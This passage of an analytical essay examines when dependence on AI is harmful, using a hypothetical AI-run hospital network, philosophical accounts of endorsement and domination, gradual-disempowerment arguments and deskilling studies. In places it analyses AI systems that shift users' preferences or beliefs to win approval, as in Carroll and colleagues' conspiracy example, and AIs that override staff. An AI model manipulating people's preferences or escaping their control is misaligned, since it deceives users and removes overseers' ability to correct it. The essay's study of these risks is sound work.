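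This difference matters to developers because they use people's preferences to train AIs. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and used the model to choose among them. Choosing by score did not change the share of disempowering answers much in either direction, so the model did not reliably filter them out on these prompts.

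The study could not observe endorsement directly, because it examined conversations one at a time and did not follow or interview users. It therefore missed any regret that they felt later and did not mention to Claude. It also had no data on how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer. Even openly expressed regret is hard to interpret, because a user whose AI-written message ended a relationship may regret the result more than having let an AI write the message. If the message worked, the user may never wonder whether it was really theirs.

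### When the AI has shaped the judge

The most serious difficulty for reflective endorsement comes from users who still believe a false story after talking to an AI, because the AI may have changed the person whose judgement is supposed to show whether the change was good. Buijsman and colleagues consider losing control over one's values much more troubling than losing the ability to code or do mental arithmetic.

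Philosophers discussed a similar problem before chatbots. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable as the model for adaptive preferences, which form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what is available, which may be sensible. Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have lived in poverty for a long time often lower their hopes to what seems possible, so they may say they are content when they are badly off.

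In the hospital network, staff who can no longer plan without the AI may come to think that planning by people was always slow and unfair. They could be right, since the network now treats more patients. They could also be dismissing human planning because they can no longer do it, as the fox dismissed the grapes he couldn't reach. Their approval alone can't show which is true.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, define the problem more precisely as "preference inversion". A person has an inverted preference if they prefer to go on delegating a task to an AI, can no longer do it to the required standard themselves, and discount or deny the loss. Someone who has kept the skill, or who knows what they traded away, is delegating rationally. Margondai and colleagues worry that a whole population could end up not wanting its abilities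 back, which would make restoring them a political problem as well as a technical one. They have not tested this theory.

Their definition leaves room for people who lose a skill and are right not to miss it, as many drivers with satellite navigation may be. If the hospital's staff take a planning test, see how badly they do and still prefer the AI, they are no longer denying anything. But "discount" could mean either underestimating how much skill one has lost, which a test can correct, or caring less about the loss than Margondai and colleagues would. If it means the second, the definition treats a difference in values as a symptom. The definition also fits the newer nurses poorly, because they never had the ability to plan.

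Outside influences such as teachers, friends and employers shape everyone's preferences, so an AI's influence is not a sufficient objection by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, partly because that status protects people from having others run their lives. If years of using an AI were enough to disqualify someone's judgement, the people who depend on AI most would have the least say about that dependence.

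### Which of a person's preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give the example of Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear whether the AI should follow her earlier request or her later one.

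AI designers usually represent what a person wants by a single reward function, R, that gives a score to each thing the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the AI can change. They then compare ways of adding up the scores over time. Two of them are

real-time reward = Σ R(θₜ)

initial reward = Σ R(θ₀)

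where θₜ is the person's state of mind at each step t and θ₀ is their state of mind at the start.

In another of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. Bob scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Over three steps, his real-time scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximises this total will convert him. An AI that goes by his initial preferences will leave him alone. But if Bob had already been a believer at the start, an AI following the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts.

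Carroll and colleagues examine eight answers to the question of whose preferences count, and find a problem with each.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI may change the person in any way that leads to approval |
| Those the person had at the start | The person's later changes of mind don't count |
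| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop better values |
| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's immediate reaction to each step | Some bad influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One privileged set, such as extrapolated volition | Somebody has to choose the right set |
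| Every set the person could come to have | One dissenting set can rule out everything except inaction |

The last answer in the table is their own proposal. An AI's way of acting is "unambiguously desirable" if the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, in every possible state of mind they might judge it from. Suppose a nurse in the hospital network gives each of three arrangements a score out of ten. One is the simpler scheduler whose plans the staff can check.

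| Arrangement | Her rating before the AI | Her rating after five years with it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 105 patients a day | 8 | 4 |
| Checkable AI, 130 patients a day | 9 | 7 |
| Present AI, 140 patients a day | 5 | 9 |

The present AI fails because the earlier nurse would reject it, even though the later nurse would choose it. The checkable AI passes because both prefer it to no AI. This result is attractive, but it depends on which states of mind count. If the nurse could also come to dislike all AI, perhaps after a bad accident, the checkable AI would fail too. Carroll and colleagues recognise that their rule may often permit only inaction.

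They assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible preferences. This makes their result stronger, because the problem remains even with that knowledge. Their examples prove that each answer can go wrong, but not how often. They also find that changing only the story behind the numbers can make the same influence seem good or bad. If Bob had been learning to enjoy a difficult kind of music, few people would mind that the AI changed his taste. The scores don't record whether the AI taught him or tricked him, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether to trust his later judgement.

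### Looking for a better judge

One way around the problem is to ask people before the AI can influence them. The hospital's staff could vote on the AI before the network adopts it. Their judgement would be independent of this AI, but they would know little about working with it, and people can be wrong about what they will want. Carroll and colleagues borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

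Judging a change in advance works better for agreeing on warning signs than for settling the outcome. Before adopting the AI, the staff could agree to reconsider if nobody could explain to patients why their operations had been postponed. Five years later, the staff might no longer care about explanations. They could then drop the condition, but only after noticing that they had changed their minds and asking themselves why.

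The network could also ask people who have never used the AI, such as staff and patients at hospitals without one. The AI has had no direct influence on them, but they may have adapted to their own circumstances. Patients who have always waited six months for an operation may regard that as normal and see little need for an AI that would shorten the wait. Preferring outsiders' views would also rule out any wisdom people had gained from using the AI.

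In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed that people who know two pleasures should judge which is better. Nurses who have worked both with and without the AI would come closest to being such judges. Their judgments would be more informative if some had switched to working with the AI and others had switched away from it, because people tend to prefer what they are used to. Even then, nurses who disliked the AI might have been the most likely to switch away, so a survey of those who did would exaggerate the objections to it.

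Christman's historical condition concerns how the staff came to approve. The network could show them what the supplier changed in its software, when the planning office closed, and what the managers knew at the time. This could distinguish those who had learned that the AI was better from those who had merely run out of alternatives. It would also expose any tricks the staff would resent.

The weakness of this approach is that the process has already shaped the people judging it. Some of the users in *Who's in Charge?* who had adopted false beliefs thanked Claude for opening their eyes, so they would probably also have accepted how they came to hold those beliefs. The historical condition is more useful when others can check the facts. Someone can show a user that no spies are following him, or show the nurses how many patients the AI has delayed. There may be no such check on a gradual change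 in how much people value explanations or human contact.

People could instead try living without the AI for a while and then judge again. Margondai and colleagues advise people to distrust their own preference for delegating a task if they haven't recently tested whether they can do it alone. For a chatbot user, a month without the chatbot is an easy test. It can also help identify adaptive preferences, which Elster thought tend to reverse when the lost option comes back. A preference that doesn't reverse is probably not adaptive.

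A short trial in the hospital network would make working without AI look worse than it is. The network people gave up treats 105 patients a day, but a trial would begin at 70. If recovery takes 548 days at a steady rate, the network would be treating only about 72 after four weeks. Staff would be comparing the AI with the disruption of losing it, and nearly all of them might want it back. A trial long enough for full recovery would mean 28,770 fewer treatments than keeping the AI, which would be hard to justify to patients for the sake of a better-informed opinion.

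A smaller trial could avoid most of this burden. One hospital in the network could train planners and then work without the AI for several months while the others kept it. Its staff would learn what competent planning by people is like, although they would still be dealing with a network that the AI ran. If they then preferred the AI, their approval would count for much more than that of colleagues who had only ever worked with it.

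### Whose endorsement counts

So far, the person whose endorsement counts has mostly been someone who uses the AI. But an AI used by hospital staff also affects patients who may never know it exists. *Who's in Charge?* and the reliance rule in Claude's constitution both concern the user, so neither determines whether a nurse's endorsement can stand in for a patient's. The staff might endorse an AI that spares them arguments about beds, while patients with complicated illnesses wait longer.

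The people affected will also disagree. A person who dislikes a chatbot can refuse to use it, but a hospital needs one schedule for everyone. If a majority vote is enough, the many patients with routine illnesses could approve an AI that neglects the few with rare ones. If everyone must agree, a single objector can block any change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to the changing values of a group, but requiring every member's agreement would make it even more likely that inaction would be the only option that passed.

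Yudkowsky looked for something between these extremes. In his scheme, a strong and clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Even before he published these rules, he worried that they could make it too hard to improve on whatever the programmers had set up first.

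His doubt applies to the hospital network too. Before the network adopts the AI, a rule that favours objectors protects the patients who don't want it. Five years later, removing the AI is the drastic step, and the same rule keeps it in place even if some patients want it gone. To treat both groups fairly, the network would have to decide which arrangement an objector is entitled to, which again means choosing a baseline.

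It could also let patients who object to the AI ask for a person to decide when they are treated, without changing the whole system. If one in twenty patients asked, the eight former planners would make about seven such decisions a day. But moving one patient up the list moves someone else down, so those decisions would still affect people who were content with the AI.

Later generations can't take part in the decision. In thirty years, every nurse and most patients may have known only hospitals run by AI. They may approve of these hospitals as people now approve of electric light, and they may be right to. Yudkowsky wanted people alive today to make some of the key decisions about the future, but he also wanted later generations to be able to reconsider them. He pointed out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and that later generations may be equally horrified by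 something people accept now.

An endorsement given today therefore can't replace the judgment of nurses thirty years from now. To judge for themselves, those nurses would need to know what the network gave up. They could learn this from old records, from a hospital that had kept its planners, or from someone who still remembered how to do the work. If none of these survived, the nurses might all sincerely approve of the AI without ever having had anything to compare it with.

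## Views that locate the harm in power or in misplaced trust

The four tests all examine the people who depend on an AI. Some writers think the harm lies elsewhere. They ask who gains power from the dependence, whether people's trust in the AI matches its reliability, or how well things turn out.

### Dependence as someone else's power

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, since someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. In his theory, A depends on B more the more A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and less the more easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. A's power over B is the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. Emerson then equates each side's power with the other side's dependence:

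power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

He left open how the two ingredients of dependence combine, so the equations show a direction but give no figure for a hospital.

The hospital network cares a great deal about treating patients and has no quick alternative to its AI, so the supplier has a lot of power over it. The network's power over the supplier depends on the supplier's other business. If the network is one of 200 equal customers, losing it would cost the supplier half a percent of its revenue. If the network provides 60 percent of the revenue, the supplier has to take its complaints seriously. The withdrawal loss is 70 patients a day in both cases and the exit cost is the same, so the exit test gives the same result for both.

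Emerson described four ways to balance an unequal relation. The weaker side can care less about what the stronger side provides, find other sources for it, give the stronger side more reason to value the relation, or join with others so that the stronger side has no one else to deal with. The first isn't open to the network, because it can't stop caring about patients. But it could line up a second supplier or keep its own planners, become a well-known customer that the supplier shows to others, or bargain jointly with other hospitals. Becoming a prized customer or joining a bargaining group would reduce the supplier's advantage without restoring any skill.

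He also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less, but the balance of power stays the same. If the AI favours short stays and the staff gradually decide that short stays are good medicine, the friction disappears, yet the supplier could impose its next demand just as easily. A survey would record the staff's new view as endorsement. Under Emerson's theory, the endorsement test should therefore also check whether people's new preference happens to suit whoever they depend on.

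### The kindly master

Emerson holds that power exists even when nobody uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and holds that living under such power is already a loss of freedom. In 1996 he defined domination as the extent to which one party can interfere in some of another's choices at will and with impunity, and *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this definition to AI. The magazine Persuasion recounts the Roman example behind the idea. A slave with a gentle and gullible master could do almost anything he liked, but the Romans still considered him unfree because he had a master. The master's good nature was no protection, since it could change. The slave lacked what Pettit calls "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return over those who govern his life.

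It may seem strange to call a well-supplied hospital "unfree", but one can object to the supplier's position without accepting Pettit's whole theory of liberty. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares his view with that of Kolodny, who also values having no other individual as master but does not tie this closely to freedom.

The supplier could use its next software update to change which patients the AI treats first. Whether it could do so with impunity depends on the contract, inspectors and whether patients can sue. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that even seemingly innocent AIs dominate citizens whose basic liberties come to depend on them. London and Heidari say that one party dominates another when it controls the other's information or circumstances well enough to get the choice it wants, whatever the other's own plans are. They worry more about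 whether such influence is legitimate than about who benefits, so a supplier could dominate a network that profits from the arrangement.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest judging whether power is legitimate by asking whether its holder gained it fairly, whether courts, elections or other institutions can check it, and whether its holder acts openly. A supplier that won its customers with a better product gained its power fairly. It may still fail the other tests if no outsider can review the AI's priorities, or if the supplier changes them without telling anyone. Askell and Carlsmith also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether most of those affected would endorse the action, so the criteria of recoverability and endorsement apply to power as well.

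Pettit's account has an advantage over the condition of caution. Modern hospitals probably fail that condition because they depend on electricity, but on Pettit's account this dependence is acceptable as long as the law stops the power company from cutting people off as it pleases.

But the view is also too permissive. Suppose the network runs its AI on its own computers, using a model that anyone can download and no supplier can alter. A fire then destroys the computers, and the network falls to 70 patients a day. Nobody dominated the network, but its patients still needed someone who could plan without the AI, and limits on power don't provide that fallback.

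Whether the AI itself could dominate people is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that only agents, including groups, can dominate. On this view, a program that merely sorts patients by a formula is a tool through which the supplier or the board exercises power. An AI that makes its own plans and can override the staff could more plausibly dominate people itself. If it left people alone only because it had good values, it would be like the kindly master. People would need a dependable way to overrule it, because making it kinder would not end the domination.

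An AI that always obeys a shutdown order gives people power over it only if they can bear the consequences of shutting it down. It also matters who can give the order. If only the supplier can stop or retrain the AI, the network still lacks that power.

Critics of Pettit's view can point out that a network with an honest supplier may go thirty years without any measurable loss. His defenders can answer that the network's managers will spend those years taking care not to annoy the supplier. The two sides disagree about whether the possibility of interference is bad in itself or only to the extent that interference is likely. If only likelihood matters, the supplier's power is one more risk to weigh against the 35 extra patients a day.

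### Trust that follows reliability

Askell and Carlsmith argue that depending on AI can be healthy if the AI is reliable and people's trust in it is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". People already depend on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or a specialist for information they can't easily check. Most patients also think it is reasonable to be in their surgeon's power during an operation.

Two hospitals might both follow an AI whose advice is right 98 percent of the time. The first would find out if that figure fell to 80 percent and would then rely on the AI less. The second follows the AI because it always has. They get equally good advice today, but only the first hospital's trust is sound.

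Few patients test their doctor. Medical schools, licensing boards, colleagues and courts do most of the checking, and patients' trust is reasonable because it is based on those checks. The view therefore requires that somebody check the AI and that the results reach the people who rely on it, instead of requiring users to be able to do the AI's job.

This is harder for AI than for older machines because of the lack of warning signs that Buijsman and colleagues describe. AIs tend to become less reliable when a case differs from their training data, but users often can't tell which cases differ. For instance, some image recognisers relied too much on colour and mistook other bright yellow objects for bananas. When Boeing's 737 Max failed in ways its pilots did not understand, people recognised this as a serious design error. Users of AI are routinely in a similar position to those pilots, and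 in experiments they rely on AI too much or too little.

Checking an AI that outperforms its checkers is harder still. Some checks don't require a better judge. Anyone can see that a schedule puts two operations in one room, and a hospital can slip in old cases whose outcome it already knows. For matters of judgement, a hypothetical calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the AI decides whether each patient can safely go home and is wrong in 2 percent of cases, while the best human reviewers are wrong in 5 percent. If their errors are independent, they disagree in

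0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068,

or 6.8 percent of cases. In 72 percent of those disagreements, the reviewer is the one who is wrong. Reviewers who always got their way would raise the error rate from 2 to 5 percent.

The reviewers can still track the AI's overall reliability. If the AI's error rate doubled to 4 percent, disagreements would rise to 8.6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing this, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they would need to review about 1,300 cases, compared with about 400 if they had the correct answers. So people can still monitor an AI that is somewhat better than they are, but more slowly, and with little ability to correct it in individual cases. As the AI improves further, their own mistakes account for a growing share of the disagreements.

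The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. Reviewers who learned their work from the AI would tend to share its mistakes and so miss them. Sensitive trust therefore needs at least a few people who learned the work in some other way, which brings back a small part of the retained-ability test.

Well-founded trust does not give users a fallback if the supplier goes bankrupt. The trust standard also conflicts directly with Pettit's view. By that standard, a kind and perfectly predictable master deserves his slave's trust, but Pettit would still object to the slavery.

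### Results, and tools as part of a person

Someone who cares only about results would treat the arguments so far as predictions that skills, ways to stop using the AI, and limits on power make people's lives go better. They would value each of these only to the extent that it does. By the earlier break-even calculation, they would adopt the AI unless they expected to lose it within about nine months or gave extra weight to the emergencies turned away after it was withdrawn.

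A well-known argument in the philosophy of mind supports this attitude. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook, while Inga, going to the same museum, remembers it. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and the paper argues that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in hers.

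Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that a person's real mental resources are the ones they always carry with them, without external aids. They reply that the brain also fails at times, through sleep, drink or injury, and that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when the person needs it. If so, testing Otto without his notebook is no fairer than testing Inga when she is drunk. By the same reasoning, the hospital's loss when the AI is withdrawn would be something like the effect of an injury. It would not show harmful dependence, just as losing memory to an injury does not show that a person was harmfully dependent on it.

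Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. He consults the notebook constantly, can get at it easily, automatically accepts what he finds there, and consciously accepted each entry before writing it down. They regard the fourth as debatable. The hospital's AI normally has the first three but lacks the fourth. It is more like a notebook that somebody else writes in, since nobody accepted tomorrow's schedule before the AI produced it.

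That difference matters because somebody else can also rewrite it. Clark and Chalmers say that the possibility of tampering does not stop the notebook from holding Otto's beliefs, because a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain as well. But surgeons seldom do this, while suppliers often update their AIs. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If an AI becomes part of the people who use it, its owner controls part of them, which strengthens the objection from power.

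Buijsman and colleagues make a more modest case for giving up abilities. They observe that technology often reduces people's autonomy in one task while increasing their overall autonomy in pursuing higher goals. For example, the planners lose control of the rota, but the network gains control over how many people it can help. This argument would relax the retained-ability test for tasks that are only means to an end. However, they worry more about lost autonomy in decision-making, and drawing up the rota includes deciding who waits.

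Someone who judges only by results would improve the four tests by asking what each safeguard sacrifices. The board would have to say how many treatments it will give up to keep its planners in practice. But such a judge may miss an effect that doesn't show up in any one hospital's results.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes such an effect. Governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices, which limits how badly they can neglect people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need its people.

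AI could make companies and states need people less, one reasonable step at a time. A company that replaces staff with a cheaper AI has less reason to care whether they stay. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Even dictators have needed police and soldiers who might refuse an order, but automated forces would not refuse. Companies and states that hold back from automating could lose to those that don't. All this can happen even if each AI does exactly what its users ask.

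Emerson's equations describe the same change. In them, people's power over an institution equals the institution's dependence on them. As the institution comes to depend on them less, they lose power over it, but they still depend on it as much as before.

Fixing one part of the system can strain another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them from AI profits, they still have an income, but the state gains economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In the severe version, people struggle to obtain land, energy or food. Someone who judged only by income and health might see steady improvement for most of this process.

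A hospital can contribute to this while passing all four tests. Suppose the network drills its staff so well that it has no dependence deficit, can easily stop using the AI, and has everyone's informed approval. It still no longer needs its planners' agreement on an ordinary day. Managers who wanted to neglect long-stay patients once had to persuade people who could refuse to draw up the list. While the AI is running, managers can do this even if the planners refuse. The view therefore adds a test of how much an institution still needs the cooperation of the people it employs and serves. One hospital's result may matter little, so somebody has to add up the results across a society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make.

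Others have described parts of the same process. Hendrycks and colleagues expect automation to make population size less important to a state's power and access to AI chips more important. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as a slow and costly step and remove it, after which people lose the capacity to object. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that delegations that are each reasonable may together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. These are all arguments about incentives, and none of them measures how fast the process is happening.

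The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these states, which need less from their citizens and can become less answerable to them. This loss of accountability isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is more hopeful. It argues that the remedies are largely political because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep the vote, but they think it will matter less once politicians rely on AIs to draft and explain laws and the state can manage without its citizens' cooperation.

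### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the mechanism proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment*. He objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats the public as onlookers, when people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which would make a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

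Jedlička's criticism is convincing against the idea of a smooth decline that nobody resists. It also suggests how the decline could be reversed, since a country that kept people in charge could show the others what they had given up. But it is weaker against the central claim, because most of his examples of resistance rely on the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. A strike works if the employer needs the strikers, and rioters can hope that soldiers will refuse to fire. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

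People can bargain for rules that preserve their influence while hospitals, companies and armies still need them. If they wait to object until they notice worse treatment, they may have little left to bargain with, and in the mild version of the scenario their treatment improves before it gets worse. Neither side has evidence on whether people will object before they lose their bargaining power. That is a reason to measure institutions' need for people now, while their services are still improving.

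## Whether skills fade when AI takes over the work, and whether they return

If people kept their skills however long an AI did their work, the hospital network could withdraw its AI with little harm, and much of the argument about retained ability would not matter. If skills faded but returned within weeks, the loss would be serious on the first night without the AI but would hardly matter by the end of the season. The evidence on whether skills fade and whether they return is thin, and most of it comes from doctors looking for growths in the bowel and from people doing exercises for school or for a small payment.

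As with the one-day exercise in the hospital network, researchers who test people just after the AI is removed can detect a dependence deficit only by comparing them with people who never had the AI. To see whether skills return, researchers have to test the same people again after weeks or months of working without it.

### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors there who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI that marks possible polyps, and they switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into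 cancer) in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was installed, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

With the AI on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent. Comparing days with and without AI in early 2022 would have suggested that the AI added 2.9 points, but the doctors had reached 28.4 percent on their own a few months earlier. If that earlier rate is the baseline, the withdrawal loss of 2.9 points consists of a net benefit of −3.1 and a dependence deficit of 6.0. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials of these AIs overstate the benefit because the doctors in the comparison group had already got used to AI. These figures are uncertain, because the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 percent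 could be chance and the earlier rate is only a rough guide to what would have happened without the AI.

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the extra workload might explain the drop in detection (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points, as one would expect if its starting rate had been high by chance. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

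In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies done by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics in three successive phases: before the AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed altogether. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes in the table, not the levels, are comparable between countries.

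| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, then returned to about their original level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse on patients they see without AI while they still use it for others, and may recover once it is removed entirely.

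That is possible, but the Norwegian trial is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose much skill by using it. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of experience in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after the AI was removed. The statistics also don't rule out a decline in the experienced group, where the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

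A Japanese study makes continuing use a less convincing explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years. The hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the same doctors worked with and without it, much as in Poland. Yet across 4,712 matched examinations, their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the other doctors' rates did not change. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved faster if they had never used it. The patients may also have differed despite the matching. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of the examinations without AI and 0.7 percent of those with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this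 gap to unmeasured differences or chance more than to the AI. He also thinks doctors may have used skills they picked up while working with AI in their examinations without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, relies on the Polish study alone for evidence about unaided skill after exposure to AI, and treats it as a signal that needs testing. The Norwegian and Japanese results seem to further weaken the case for a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists, though a temporary dip remains plausible.

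How easily such a dip could be reversed depends partly on whether doctors have lost a skill or redirected their attention, a distinction Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) draw in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. A doctor who expects the AI to mark polyps may scan the screen less and concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on. That habit might disappear in days, whereas forgetting what a flat adenoma looks like would take longer to correct. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

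The colonoscopy studies are relevant mainly to the test of retained ability, and to only one part of it, performing the work. In these studies, the doctor still does the whole examination when using AI. An AI that examined patients by itself would take away all of the practice, and these studies don't show how that would affect doctors' skills.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Laboratory experiments can randomly assign who gets AI, which removes many of the doubts about the Polish study, but they are short and use small tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In one, 354 American adults did fifteen fraction problems, and about half of them could ask GPT-5 for help with the first twelve. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems,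 the AI group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

Part of that gap came from the design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI helped weak participants meet this requirement. That left 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the other, which had lost its weakest members. A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone without AI beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 percent versus 77 percent, or 0.2 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. An experiment on reading comprehension had results in the same direction.

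How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with access said they had mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89 percent. The groups had scored alike beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who ignored it may simply have been more determined.

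People are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in ten minutes. More likely, they had missed some practice and got used to not trying, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of deskilling in the usual sense. It is better evidence about how hard it is to stop using AI, since people who have become less willing to struggle with a problem will find it harder to quit and to relearn what the AI did for them. How long this reluctance lasts is unknown.

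*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not, though slower solvers may have been more likely to ask. The study also found that people's scores with the AI overstated how well they would do without it. The reflective endorsement test has to account for this, because staff who judge their own competence by their results with an AI will underestimate how much skill they have given up.

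People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which participants learned a diagnostic task, some alone and some with advice from an AI that was usually right but always wrong about one kind of case. When they later worked without the AI, the group that had trained with it got that kind of case wrong 26 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the group that had trained alone. On new, ambiguous cases, the AI-trained group chose the answer the AI had favoured 76 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the other group. The AI-trained group was slightly more accurate on the remaining cases.

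These people might have passed a test of doing the work themselves, but they would supervise the AI poorly. In the hospital network, nurses who learned bed planning from an AI that favours short stays might be able to plan without it but still favour short stays.

Feedback may help somewhat. Cabitza and Vicente compared three kinds of AI support among 221 people. Those who were told after each decision whether they were right went on to score 56 percent on cases that depended on a hidden criterion, compared with 48 percent for those who had received only advice. But all those cases called for a positive diagnosis, so the feedback group may just have become more inclined to give one. The feedback group did worse on the ordinary cases, and the groups scored about the same overall.

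### Skills that people never acquire

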